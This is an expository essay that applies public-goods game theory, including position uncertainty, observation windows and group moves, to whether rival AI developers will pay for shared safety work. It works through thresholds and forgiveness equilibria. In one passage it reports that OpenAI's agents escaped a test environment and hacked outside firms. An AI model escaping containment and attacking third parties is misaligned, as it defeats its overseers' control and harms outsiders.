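# Sequential voluntary contributions to AI safety when developers see only part of the record

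## The shared good, the order of moves and why contributions usually collapse

The voluntary provision of a public good is an old problem in economics. Several parties would all gain if everyone paid for something, but each gains more by letting the others pay. AI safety raises this problem in a sequential form. Suppose six companies build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, and decide one after another whether to pay for safety work that helps all six, with nobody able to force them. Will any of them pay, and what would each need to know about the others' choices for paying to make sense?

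*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all, such as a stable climate, and that one party can use without leaving less for others. The paper suggests that markets may supply too little AI safety because the company that provides it bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, while its rivals can benefit without paying. Economists call this free-riding. Here, a shared safety good means any safety work or restraint that benefits all developers, whoever provides it. A published method for catching dangerous behaviour in models would qualify, and so might a decision to slow down.

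People inside the companies describe their position similarly. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any lab from slowing down alone. The petition is good evidence of how insiders see the incentives, but measuring those incentives requires a model.

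### The linear public goods game

The usual model is the linear public goods game. In the version that Gallice and Monzón use in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (2019), each of n players, here developers, chooses once between contribution, which means paying one unit towards the shared good, and defection, which means paying nothing. Every unit produces a total benefit of r, the return, and the n developers split that benefit equally. If k of the other developers contribute, a developer's payoff is:

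- from contributing, (r/n)(k + 1) − 1
- from defecting, (r/n)k

With n = 6 and r = 3, a developer who contributes 1 gets back 3/6 = 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. The six developers together receive 3 from that contribution, a net gain of 2.

| Other developers that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
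| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, a developer gets 0.5 more by defecting than by contributing. If all six developers defect, each ends with 0, but each would have ended with 2 if they had all contributed.

The dilemma exists only when r is between 1 and n. If r is below 1, safety work takes more from the developer than it gives to everyone combined. If r is above n, a developer gets back more than it puts in, even if no one else contributes. Some safety work is probably like this. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a breach had forced the company to pause its model training, after its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms. A developer might well take such a step for its own protection. The game is about the remaining work, whose benefit goes mostly to others.

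The return of 3 is an illustration, not an estimate for AI, though it falls within the range of 1.6 to 4 that Gallice and Monzón cite as typical of laboratory experiments. The yes-or-no choice is a fairly harmless simplification, since their results also hold when players pick an amount from a finite scale. Equal shares are a bigger assumption, because a company with more to lose from an accident gains more from everyone's safety work.

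### Simultaneous moves and a known order

If all six developers decide at the same time, none can influence another's choice. Each compares the two columns of the table and defects. Defection by all six is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone.

What developers know about earlier decisions matters more here than when they decide. Gallice and Monzón point out that players who see nothing of earlier moves are in the same situation as players who move simultaneously. If six developers decided months apart, in strict order, but each kept its decision secret, they would still be playing the simultaneous game.

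Even when moves are visible, contributions collapse if the developers know the order. The first developer would contribute if its example brought in the other five, since it would end with 2 instead of 0. But the sixth developer has nobody left to influence. Even after five contributions, it gets 2.5 by defecting and 2 by contributing, so it defects. The fifth developer can predict this and knows that its own contribution would not change what the sixth does. Contributing would mean giving up 1 to get 0.5 back, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to the fourth developer and to each one before it, so nobody contributes.

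Economists call this reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction". Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025), in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, use it to predict that contributions in a known order will be no higher than in simultaneous play. The prediction depends on the strong assumption that every player cares only about its own payoff and expects the others to reason the same way. The students in their experiment kept contributing even when they knew their positions.

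### When moving in sequence lowers the total

*Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, by the economist Hal Varian (published in a journal in 1994 under a slightly different title), shows that contributing in sequence does worse than contributing simultaneously in some settings. Varian's two contributors choose how much to give, and each further unit of the good is worth less to them than the one before. Each therefore has an amount it would fund alone. The second mover gives just enough to bring the total up to its own amount, or nothing if the first has already given that much. A first mover who foresees this can give less and leave the second to make up the difference.

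If the contributor who values the good less moves first, total contributions are the same as in simultaneous play, because the other contributor provides the whole amount in either case. If the contributor who values the good more moves first, the total may fall to the smaller amount that the other would contribute alone.

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which two players each received 17 tokens and the shared account was worth more to one of them. In simultaneous play, theory predicts that the high-value player contributes 15 tokens and the low-value player none. When the high-value player moves first, the predicted contributions are 0 and 6. The predicted total falls from 15 to 6, while the high-value player's earnings rise from 1,150 points to 1,340. Actual contributions fell less than predicted,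 from an average of 14.3 tokens per pair in simultaneous play to 10.2 when the high-value player moved first.

This effect cannot arise in the linear game. Each unit returns r/n to its giver, which is less than the unit cost, so no developer would fund any amount alone and a second mover has nothing to top up. The total is zero in either order. Which model fits better depends on the safety work. Varian's result applies if one developer would pay for a basic set of safety tests whatever its rivals did, because it then has a reason to announce early that it will do little and let a rival step in. If nobody would start alone, the linear game is the better guide, and the work can be funded only if later developers respond to contributions by contributing too.

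### Threats that are worth carrying out

A developer can make its contribution depend on what it sees, for example by following the rule "We will contribute if the last two developers did." Such a rule contains a threat, because a developer that defects may lose the contributions of those that come after it. The rule alone does not establish whether the later developers would carry out that threat.

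Gallice and Monzón use a standard called sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson proposed in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). It requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, even in situations that nobody expects to arise. Since a player may not know what happened before its turn, the standard pairs strategies with beliefs. Each move must be the best one given what the player believes about earlier play, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. A player that sees something unexpected must attribute it to rare mistakes.

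In the example, a developer that has just seen a defection saves a net 0.5 by defecting too. But if it contributes, it might lead every later developer to contribute as well. If those extra contributions are worth more to it than 0.5, it will not carry out the threat to defect, and an earlier developer that foresees this can defect without being punished.

A proof that contributions can survive in a credible equilibrium does not establish that developers will end up in that equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium of the linear game for any return between 1 and n, because if no developer responds to what it sees, a contribution influences nobody and loses the contributor money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find multiple equilibria in a quite different model, in which two AI firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster.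 At intermediate levels of risk, full-speed racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

### Not knowing one's place

Backward induction requires the last developer to know it is last. Gallice and Monzón remove that knowledge by introducing position uncertainty. Their players know how many of them there are, but each is equally likely to hold any place in the order and sees only what its immediate predecessors did. Suppose everyone contributes unless they see a defection. If one developer defects, those after it will defect too. A developer that sees only contributions may be last, with nobody to influence, or may have several others behind it. It therefore weighs what it gives up by contributing against the later contributions it would sustain, averaged over the places it could hold. If the return on contributions is above a certain threshold, contributing is the better choice for every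 developer, including the last. The players are self-interested and move only once, so the result does not depend on repeated play.

### Three ways for a record to be partial

Developers see only part of what their rivals have done, which can mean three different things. Gallice and Monzón's result covers only one of them, the short window. A developer with a window of m sees the last m moves accurately and nothing earlier. With m = 2, the fifth developer sees what the third and fourth did but does not directly see what the first two did. *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2023) extends the model to groups that move in turn and uses "incomplete sample" in the same sense, with players seeing, without error, the total that the last few groups gave.

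A later developer may also be unable to see a contribution that falls inside the window, perhaps because the work took place inside a company that published nothing about it. The damage depends on what the later developer assumes when it sees no record of a move. If it assumes the earlier developer contributed, anyone can secretly defect and escape the consequences. If it assumes the earlier developer did not, a developer that contributed but cannot show it sets off the same collapse as one that never contributed. Fudenberg and Koh study a related kind of secrecy, in which a firm's rival sees its internal capabilities only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before the rival responds and makes restraint harder to sustain.

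A contribution is misread when a later developer sees it but takes it for a defection. For example, a company might hold back a model for safety reasons while its rivals attribute the delay to engineering trouble. Under the strict rule, one such error can stop all later contributions. If the fourth of six developers misreads the third's contribution, it defects, and the fifth and sixth see that defection and defect too. Three units go into the shared good instead of six, and with r = 3 the developers' combined payoff falls from 12 to 6, although none of them set out to free-ride.

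The theory therefore suits AI developers only if the safety work they cannot see one another doing lies in the distant past. Gaps and errors in their information about the latest moves work against the result.

### What counts as enforcement

Enforcement means a penalty that an outside body imposes or a binding contract provides for, such as a regulator's fine or damages for breach. A rival's decision to stop contributing does not count, even if it hurts as much as a fine would. The strict rule works entirely through such withdrawals, and in this sense the group version of the model yields contributions "without any kind of enforcement mechanism". Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back today because each expects the other to resume racing if it fails to hold back.

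The assumption that nobody can compel the developers is a simplification, but not a large one for the United States. As of September 2026, the Trump administration had "largely resisted binding AI regulation", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Contracts between developers face a different obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the labs that working with competitors may bring antitrust scrutiny, and cites a request from Anthropic for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

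An agreement without penalties does not enforce restraint either. On November 30, 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman had called for the labs to agree on limits to their systems' intelligence, and to raise those limits only once the required safeguards were ready. If the labs adopted such limits but no court or regulator could punish a breach, each lab would still have to decide whether to bear the burden of restraint or leave it to the others.

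## Working out whether developers who act one at a time will contribute

Gallice and Monzón use one inequality to determine whether a contribution brings in enough later ones to cover its cost. The inequality depends on the return r, the number of developers n and the window m. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and is worth following because it introduces the assumptions one at a time, and some are much more plausible for AI companies than others.

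### How the game runs

The developers all know n, r and m, but not their place in the random order. When a developer's turn comes, it learns how many of the last m developers contributed, but not which ones.

The first m developers see fewer than m earlier moves, so they can infer their position. With m = 2, a developer that sees no moves must be first, and one that sees a single move must be second. Developers from third place on all see two moves, so they don't know their exact position.

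Suppose every developer follows the strict rule and contributes unless a defection is visible in the window. With m = 2, the sixth developer never sees the first one's move. But if the first defects, each later developer sees a defection and defects too, so defection is punished even when the window is short.

### Deriving the threshold

Take a developer that sees m contributions and no defection. Everyone before it has contributed. If it contributes as well, everyone after it will do the same, and its payoff is

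(r/n) × n − 1 = r − 1

whatever its place. If it defects, everyone after it will defect too. In place t it has t − 1 contributors ahead of it, so defecting pays

(r/n)(t − 1).

This grows with t because an early developer that defects loses many later contributions, while a late one has already received most of what it will get.

The developer does not know t, but a full window rules out the first m places. Since everyone has contributed so far, its window would look the same in any of the places from m + 1 to n, and it treats them as equally likely. On average it has (n + m − 1)/2 developers ahead of it. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if

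r − 1 ≥ (r/n) × (n + m − 1)/2.

Collecting the terms in r gives the threshold:

r ≥ 2n/(n − m + 1).

Gallice and Monzón write the condition as r ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)), which gives the same threshold. *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* derives the same condition for the special case where each group has one member.

The developers in the first m places know their positions, but they need no separate condition. Fewer contributors come before them than before the average developer with a full window, so they get less from defecting. Any return high enough to make the other developers contribute is therefore high enough for them too.

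### Six developers, a return of 3 and a window of two

With n = 6 and r = 3, each contribution returns 0.5 to every developer. In the simultaneous game, contributing always cost a developer a net 0.5, because the others' choices stayed fixed. Here the later developers respond, and the comparison changes:

| Place in the order | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
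| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 |

A developer that sees two contributions could be third, fourth, fifth or sixth. Defecting would yield 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 respectively, an average of 1.75. Contributing yields 2, so the developer contributes. The return of 3 is well above the threshold for this case, which is 12/5 = 2.4.

Counting contributions gives the same margin. Each contribution is worth 0.5 to a developer, so it needs two, its own and one more, to recover the unit it puts in. Its decision controls four contributions, including its own, from the third place and only one from the sixth. The average over the four places is 2.5 contributions, worth 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the unit it puts in.

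The margin is thin, and the sixth developer loses by the arrangement, since it would take the 2.5 if it knew it was last. Even an unreliable hint about its place would make it less willing to contribute. Gallice and Monzón show that the required return rises with the accuracy of developers' signals about their place.

Their players are risk-neutral, which means they care only about their average payoff. Some aversion to risk would not undermine the result. A developer that trusts the others to follow the rule gets 2 for certain by contributing, while its payoff from defecting depends on its place in the order, which it does not know. It cannot be sure, however, that the others will follow the rule.

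### Why seeing less helps

For six developers, the threshold rises quickly with the length of the window:

| Window (m) | Places a developer with a full window could hold | Average payoff from defecting at r = 3 | Threshold for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 |

Each extra move a developer can see rules out one more early place it might hold in the order. A developer that has seen four contributions knows it is fifth or sixth and that at most one other developer is still to move. At r = 3 it prefers to defect. The fourth developer can work this out and also knows its own place, so it has no reason to contribute, because its followers will defect anyway. The first three reason the same way, and nobody contributes. With a window of three and r = 3, a developer is exactly indifferent,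 so a slightly lower return would be enough to stop contributions.

A window of five fails whenever there is a dilemma, that is, whenever r is below 6. The sixth developer sees all five earlier moves, so it knows it is last. It would contribute only if r were at least 6, because only then would it get back at least as much as it contributed.

The advantage of seeing less stops at one move, since developers that see nothing are back in the simultaneous game.

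Adding developers while keeping the window fixed lowers the threshold. With m = 2, it is 2.67 for four developers, 2.4 for six and about 2.1 for twenty. Anwar and Georgalos (2023), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, set the return in their four-player laboratory test at 3, partly because it exceeds 2.67. Three developers with a window of two cannot sustain contributions, since the third sees everything. In a field as small as frontier AI, whether a window counts as short therefore depends on the number of companies, because seeing two moves out of six leaves much more uncertainty than seeing two out of three.

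### Why a developer would carry out the threat

So far we have assumed that a developer who sees a defection will also defect, but it might prefer to contribute and restart the sequence of contributions.

Suppose m = 2 and a developer sees a defection. Contributing can help only if the next developer then sees no defection. If the most recent move was a defection, the next developer will still see it and defect regardless. This is true whether the move before it was a contribution or a defection, and also for the second developer, who sees only the first move. If the most recent move was a contribution and the one before it was a defection, the defection is about to drop out of view, and a contribution now would lead later developers to contribute too.

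The developer sees only the total, so it must judge which of these happened. Under the strict rule, developers defect only after seeing a defection, so the first defection must be a mistake. A contribution followed by a defection therefore takes one mistake, while the reverse order takes at least two, because somebody must also have contributed after seeing a defection. Sequential equilibrium treats mistakes as vanishingly rare, so the probability of two is negligible compared with that of one. The developer concludes that its immediate predecessor defected and that it cannot repair the record. Defecting then saves it a net 0.5, so the threat is credible.

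Gallice and Monzón's proof for longer windows follows the same logic. One contribution can clear the window of defections only if the sole defection in it is the oldest move, and such a history requires at least m mistakes. The conclusion holds for every return below n.

The strict rule depends on developers seeing only totals. A real company would often know which rival did what. If a developer could see that the defection came first and the contribution second, it would know that by contributing it could ensure the next developer saw no defection. With six developers and a window of two, it would want to contribute at any return above 3, assuming that all mistakes are equally likely. The strict rule would then break down as it does with a window of one.

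### Forgiveness when only one move is visible

With m = 1, a developer that sees a defection can always get later developers to contribute by contributing itself. The next developer sees only that contribution, so under the strict rule it contributes, and so does everyone after it.

Whether a developer gains by contributing after it sees a defection depends on how many developers come after it. Seeing a defection suggests that it is late in the sequence, because a single mistake by any earlier developer is enough to produce one. The second developer has one predecessor that could have made the mistake and the sixth has five, so the relative odds of being second, third, fourth, fifth or sixth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A developer that contributes from those places would produce 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 contributions respectively, including its own. The weighted average is 35/15, or about 2.33 contributions,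 which at r = 3 is worth 1.17 to the developer. That is more than the 1 it puts in, so it would contribute.

The strict rule fails if the next developer is sure to put things right, because a developer that sees a contribution can then keep its unit and lose nothing. Everyone would do the same. As *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* puts it, there is "no credible punishment for defectors". For n developers, the weighted average is (n + 1)/3 contributions, each worth r/n, so the strict rule holds with a window of one only while r is at most 3 − 3/(n + 1). For six developers, that means a return between 2 and about 2.57.

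Above that level, Gallice and Monzón restore full contribution with partial forgiveness. A developer always contributes after seeing a contribution. After seeing a defection, it contributes with probability γ. If later developers might forgive anyway, repairing the record is worth less, because some of the contributions it brings in would have come regardless. At the right γ, a developer facing a defection is indifferent between contributing and defecting, and is therefore willing to leave the choice to chance. The equation for γ is

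2/γ − (n − 1)(1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ) / (γn − 1 + (1 − γ)ⁿ) = n/r.

The left side is the number of contributions that a developer expects to add by contributing after a defection, counting its own and those of later developers that would otherwise have defected. The right side is the number it must add to recover its unit. For n = 6 and r = 3, that number is two and γ is about 0.21. Anwar and Georgalos solved the equation for four players and found γ = 0.528 at a return of 3 and 0.12 at a return of 2.5.

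A higher return requires more forgiveness. With six developers, γ rises to about 0.54 at r = 4 and 0.79 at r = 5. Developers are more tempted to repair the record when contributions are more valuable, and only the prospect that others will repair it anyway limits that temptation.

This part of the result requires each developer to expect the same γ from all the others, even though nobody defects in equilibrium and so they never observe how forgiving the others are. An indifferent developer also has no reason to forgive 21% of the time rather than 5% or 50%. In the six-developer game at r = 3, if developers came to expect forgiveness more than about 32% of the time, even a developer that had just seen a contribution would do better to defect.

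A window of one allows full contribution at returns between 2 and 2.4, but a window of two does not. At a return of 3, both windows allow it, but the shorter one requires forgiveness, which reduces the gain from contributing after a contribution to about 0.14. With a window of two, the strict rule is enough and the gain is 0.25. For six developers with a return near 3, making two moves visible therefore seems safer.

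### Why nobody contributes below the threshold

Gallice and Monzón prove that if the return is too low for the strict rule to work, no other rule can do better, even one meant to get only half the developers to contribute.

The strict rule gives a developer the strongest possible reason to contribute, because everyone behind it contributes if it does and nobody behind it contributes if it does not. Under any other rule, its contribution can lead to at most that many later contributions, and usually leads to fewer. Each unit contributed returns r/n to the developer, so it needs n/r contributions in all, including its own, to recover the unit it gives. Whatever the rule, then, a developer will contribute only if it expects at least n/r − 1 later developers to contribute.

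With six developers, a window of two and a return of 2, a contribution is worth a third of a unit to each developer, so a contributor needs two others to contribute after it. Developers in places three to six do not know their position. If all four contribute, they have 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors after them, an average of 1.5. If only some of them contribute, the average falls, because any G contributors have an average of (G − 1)/2 contributors after them, wherever they stand in the order. Gallice and Monzón illustrate this in an early version of the paper with ten players, five of whom contribute at scattered places after the first. These five have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors after them, an average of 2.

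In equilibrium, the developers' expectations must be right on average. Each contributor needs to expect at least 2 later contributors, but the true average cannot exceed 1.5, so nobody in positions three to six can be contributing. The second developer knows its position and that nobody after it will contribute, so it defects, and so does the first. Raising the return to 2.4 lowers the number needed to exactly 1.5, so the threshold is 2.4.

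The prediction therefore changes abruptly. Riyanto and colleagues give an example with eight players and a return of 3. With two visible moves, an equilibrium with full contribution exists, but with five, the only equilibrium has no contributions. If the return rises to 5, full contribution is possible even with five visible moves. This makes the theory hard to apply. If we estimate the return for six AI developers at somewhere between 2 and 3, with two visible moves, that estimate is compatible with no one contributing and with everyone contributing.

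The proof assumes that players care only about their own payoff. A developer that also values safety for its own sake may contribute at returns where the theory predicts no contribution.

### Above the threshold, two outcomes remain possible

Below the threshold, the result predicts that self-interested developers will not contribute. Above it, Gallice and Monzón prove only that an equilibrium with full contribution exists. Universal defection is also an equilibrium there, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium the developers will play.

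The developer in the earlier example sees two contributions, with n = 6 and r = 3. If it believes that the developers after it follow the strict rule, it contributes because it expects an average gain of 0.25. If it believes that they will defect whatever they see, it expects to get back only 0.5 from contributing 1. The window, the return and the uncertainty about its place are the same in both cases, so only its expectation of the others differs. Either expectation is correct if every developer shares it.

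How confident would it have to be? Suppose it gives probability p to the later developers all following the strict rule, and 1 − p to their all defecting regardless. On average it has 1.5 developers behind it, so the gain from contributing is

0.5 + p × 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.75p − 0.5,

and it contributes only if p is at least two-thirds. At the bare threshold of 2.4 it would need to be certain. At a return of 4, one-third would do. Clearing the threshold by a wide margin is thus worth much more than just clearing it, although the theorem makes no distinction between the two.

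A visible contribution does not guarantee that later developers will contribute, even though it might seem to show what the contributor expects of them. In the equilibrium where everybody defects, a later developer that sees a contribution treats it as a mistake and defects anyway. This belief is consistent, so sequential equilibrium permits it. It may be unnatural for AI companies, which can explain publicly why they contributed and what they hope others will do. But the explanation would then be what makes the belief unnatural, and the model leaves explanations out.

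The best argument for expecting the good equilibrium is that all six developers prefer it, because each gets 2 instead of 0. Researchers who test the theory tend to start from that equilibrium. Riyanto and colleagues, for instance, derive their hypotheses by comparing the "best equilibrium achievable" under each arrangement. This is a sensible way to design an experiment, but a weaker basis for relying on contributions that nobody can compel, since the developers could all understand the game perfectly and still all defect.

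### The prisoner's dilemma version

The argument carries over to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player that defects gains at the expense of each rival separately. In Gallice and Monzón's version, players choose once, in sequence, and each player's choice applies in a separate encounter with every other player. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l, where g is the gain from exploiting a rival and l is the loss from being exploited.

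A developer that sees only cooperation can cooperate and collect n − 1 in total. If it defects, it takes 1 + g from each developer ahead of it and nothing from those behind. With (n + m − 1)/2 developers ahead on average, cooperation is the better choice if

g ≤ 1 − 2m/(n + m − 1).

This condition applies for windows of two or more. For six developers and a window of two, g can be at most 3/7, or about 0.43. The limit falls to 0.25 with a window of three and to zero with a window of five. As before, a short window helps cooperation, and complete information about earlier moves rules it out. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested this version in the laboratory in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*.

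The loss l does not appear in the condition because nobody is exploited in the cooperative equilibrium, but it matters a great deal to a developer that doubts the others. With six developers, a window of two and g = 0.2, the condition holds easily. Yet a developer that thinks the later ones may all defect whatever it does needs to be about 73% sure that they will follow the strict rule before it cooperates if l = 1, and about 87% sure if l = 3. When a company could lose its place in the market by holding back while rivals continue, it may not cooperate even if the return or g satisfies the theorem.

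## Working out whether developers who act in groups will contribute

The one-at-a-time model assumes that each developer can see at least its immediate predecessor's choice before making its own. Companies often can't. Several may settle their safety plans within the same few weeks, before any of them knows what the others have decided. They then play a simultaneous game among themselves and a sequential game with everyone who moves later.

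*A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty* (Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta, 2022) extended Gallice and Monzón's model to this case. Its example was a crowdfunding site that updates its total only occasionally, so people who give between two updates decide without seeing what the others gave. *Efficient Public Good Provision in a Multipolar World* (Anwar, Bruno and colleagues, 2023) changed the threshold and made blocks of countries the main example. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the work in 2025 as *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups*.

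### How one defection spoils a group's record

The n developers are randomly divided into b groups of s members each, so n = bs, and the groups act in a random order. Members of a group choose at the same time. Each sees how many units the previous m groups contributed in total, but not who contributed them. As before, only the first m groups can work out their place in the order.

Suppose twelve developers act in four groups of three, with a window of one group, and everyone follows the strict rule. If all three members of the first group contribute, the second group sees a total of 3 and contributes too. If one of them defects, the second group sees a total of 2 and knows that somebody defected, so all three of its members defect. The third group then sees a total of 0, and contributions never resume.

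A developer whose two group-mates contribute therefore decides alone whether all the later groups contribute. Economists call such a player pivotal. Anwar and colleagues (2023) compare each group's situation to a threshold public goods game, where a good is produced only if contributions reach a set level. Here every member must contribute to reach that level, and no member can make up for another because nobody can give more than one unit.

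Members contribute in the simultaneous game because each one is pivotal. All three would defect if nobody were watching, but when later groups are watching, a member that defects keeps its own unit and loses everything those groups would have given.

### Deriving the threshold for groups

A developer that contributes after seeing a clean record gets r − 1, as before. If it defects, it still benefits from what earlier groups gave and from its group-mates' contributions, because its group-mates choose at the same time and cannot react. For a developer in the group at place t, earlier groups give s(t − 1) units and group-mates give s − 1, or st − 1 in all.

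For the twelve developers in groups of three, with a return of 4, each unit is worth a third of a unit to every developer:

| Place of the group | Units a lone defector still benefits from | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.67 | 3 |

A developer that sees a full group of contributors could be in the second, third or fourth group. Defecting would bring it 2.67 on average, so it contributes.

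In general, a developer with a full window treats the places from m + 1 to b as equally likely, and their average is (b + m + 1)/2. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if

r − 1 ≥ (r/n) × (s(b + m + 1)/2 − 1).

Substituting n = bs and collecting the terms in r gives

r ≥ 2n/(s(b − m − 1) + 2).

Anwar and colleagues (2023) write the same condition differently, with n − s(m + 1) + 2 in the denominator. Their worked example has ten players in pairs with a window of two groups, and both forms give a threshold of 10/3. If s is 1, the condition becomes the one for developers who move one at a time.

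For twelve developers, the threshold climbs steeply with the size of the groups:

| Group size | Number of groups | Threshold, window of one group | Threshold, window of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 (impossible) |
| 6 | 2 | 12 (impossible) | impossible |

With 12 developers, r cannot reach a threshold of 12, because the game is a dilemma only while r is below n. If the developers form two groups of six, the second group sees the first and knows it is last, so by backward induction neither group contributes. The same happens whenever the window covers every group but one, so the strict rule needs at least m + 2 groups.

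Groups raise the threshold for two reasons. First, a window of one group covers s decisions instead of one, which leaves a developer less doubt about its place. Twelve developers who moved singly and saw the last four decisions would need a return of 2.67. The same twelve in groups of four, with one group visible, also see four decisions but need a return of 4. The remaining difference comes from the second reason, which is that group members move simultaneously and so can't punish each other's defections. If the twelve moved singly and we divided their line into blocks of four, each developer would have on average 1.5 members of its block behind it who would punish a defection.

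With only six developers, contributions are hard to sustain when developers act in groups. Three pairs with a window of one need a return of at least 3, so at the return of 3 used in the earlier examples, each developer is indifferent between contributing and not contributing. Two groups of three need a return of at least 6.

### The contributions missing from the 2022 version

Readers who find the 2022 working paper will see a much more encouraging condition. In the notation used here, Anwar and colleagues (2022) give it as

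r ≥ 2n/(2n − s(b + m − 1)).

With a window of one, this equals 2 for any group size, which the paper states as a separate theorem. Having developers act in groups would then make contributions no harder to sustain.

The bound follows from comparing r − 1 with (r/n) × s(b + m − 1)/2. The second quantity is a lone defector's average benefit from the earlier groups, and it leaves out the s − 1 units from group-mates. The inequality printed in the proof also has two symbols in the wrong places, but the stated bound matches this reading. Adding s − 1 to s(b + m − 1)/2 gives s(b + m + 1)/2 − 1, the figure on which the 2023 condition is based.

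Leaving out the defector's group-mates changes the prediction. Suppose the twelve developers in groups of three have a return of 2.5 and see one group. Contributing yields 1.5. If only the earlier groups are counted, a defector still benefits from an average of 6 contributed units, worth 1.25, so contributing looks better. Including its two group-mates raises the average to 8 units, worth 1.67, so defecting is better. The error disappears when s is 1, so the 2022 bound still agrees with Gallice and Monzón's for single players.

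The 2022 paper's example of unequal groups has a similar problem. The example has groups of one, two and two, with a window of two, and the paper reports that players would contribute at a return r as low as 5/9. But when r is below 1, each unit contributed produces less than one unit for all players combined. A player that sees two earlier groups also knows it is in the last of the three, so it would contribute only if r were at least 5, and the assumption that r is below n rules that out.

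### How much each member must trust the others

The threshold assumes that every developer is certain its group-mates will contribute. If one of them is going to defect, the group's record will include a defection whatever the others do, so a contribution returns only r/n to the developer who makes it.

We can put numbers on the trust this takes. When its group-mates all contribute, a developer's choice controls its own unit and every unit from later groups, which for a developer with a full window comes to 1 + s(b − m − 1)/2 on average. It needs n/r units to break even. Now suppose it is sure that later groups will follow the strict rule, but thinks each group-mate will contribute only with probability q. The later units then depend on all s − 1 of them, so it contributes if

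1 + q^(s − 1) × s(b − m − 1)/2 ≥ n/r.

With twelve developers, a window of one and a return of 5, q must be at least 35% in pairs, 68% in groups of three and 89% in groups of four. Although the return is above the threshold in all three cases, each company in a group of four rivals would need to be almost sure that the others would contribute, without having seen their choices.

### Why a single member cannot repair the record

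One advantage of groups is that they make the threat to defect easier to believe. When developers move one at a time and see only one earlier move, a developer that sees a defection can restart contributions by contributing. With twelve developers, that temptation makes the strict rule fail at any return above about 2.77.

In a group of two or more, every member sees the same defection, and under the strict rule a member's group-mates will all defect. If that member contributes, the next group sees a total of 1 instead of the required s and still defects. The contributor gives up 1 and gets back only r/n, which is a net loss because r is below n. The strict rule therefore works with a window of one at every return from the group threshold up to n.

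The advantage also holds when companies can see which rival did what. This knowledge could undermine the strict rule among developers that move one at a time, but a group member that has it still can't clear the record of defections, because its group-mates are about to defect.

However, this depends on group-mates not agreeing to act together. Suppose twelve developers move in pairs, with a window of one and a return of 4, and one pair sees a defection. If both members contribute, the next pair sees a clean record and contributions resume. Seeing a defection suggests that the pair is late in the order, but on average 1.33 pairs still follow it. Each member's contribution then secures 3.67 units including its own, which are worth 1.22 to that member, more than the one unit it contributes. The two could promise to restart together without a contract, since each would want to keep the promise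 as long as the other did. Restarting is useful after an honest mistake, but if developers expect every group to do it, a deliberate defector loses no contributions from later groups.

### Forgiveness when the whole group must forgive

Under the strict rule, one mistake ends contributions. Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore also look for equilibria, with a window of one, in which each developer that sees a defection still contributes with probability γ, independently of the others in its group.

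A developer that moves alone gains less from forgiving the more the others forgive. For a member of a group, the gain first rises with γ and then falls. When γ is close to 0, the other members will almost certainly defect, so one member's forgiveness is wasted. When γ is close to 1, forgiving makes little difference because the next group would probably have contributed even after another defection.

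If the return is high enough, there are two values of γ at which a developer that sees a defection is indifferent between forgiving it, by contributing, and defecting. For twelve developers in pairs with a return of 8, these values are about 0.25 and 0.68. The higher value is stable because a small rise in γ makes forgiving worse than defecting, which pushes γ back down. At the lower value, a small rise makes forgiving better than defecting, which pushes γ further up. The 2023 paper concludes that in the stable equilibrium, members of larger groups are individually more likely to forgive.

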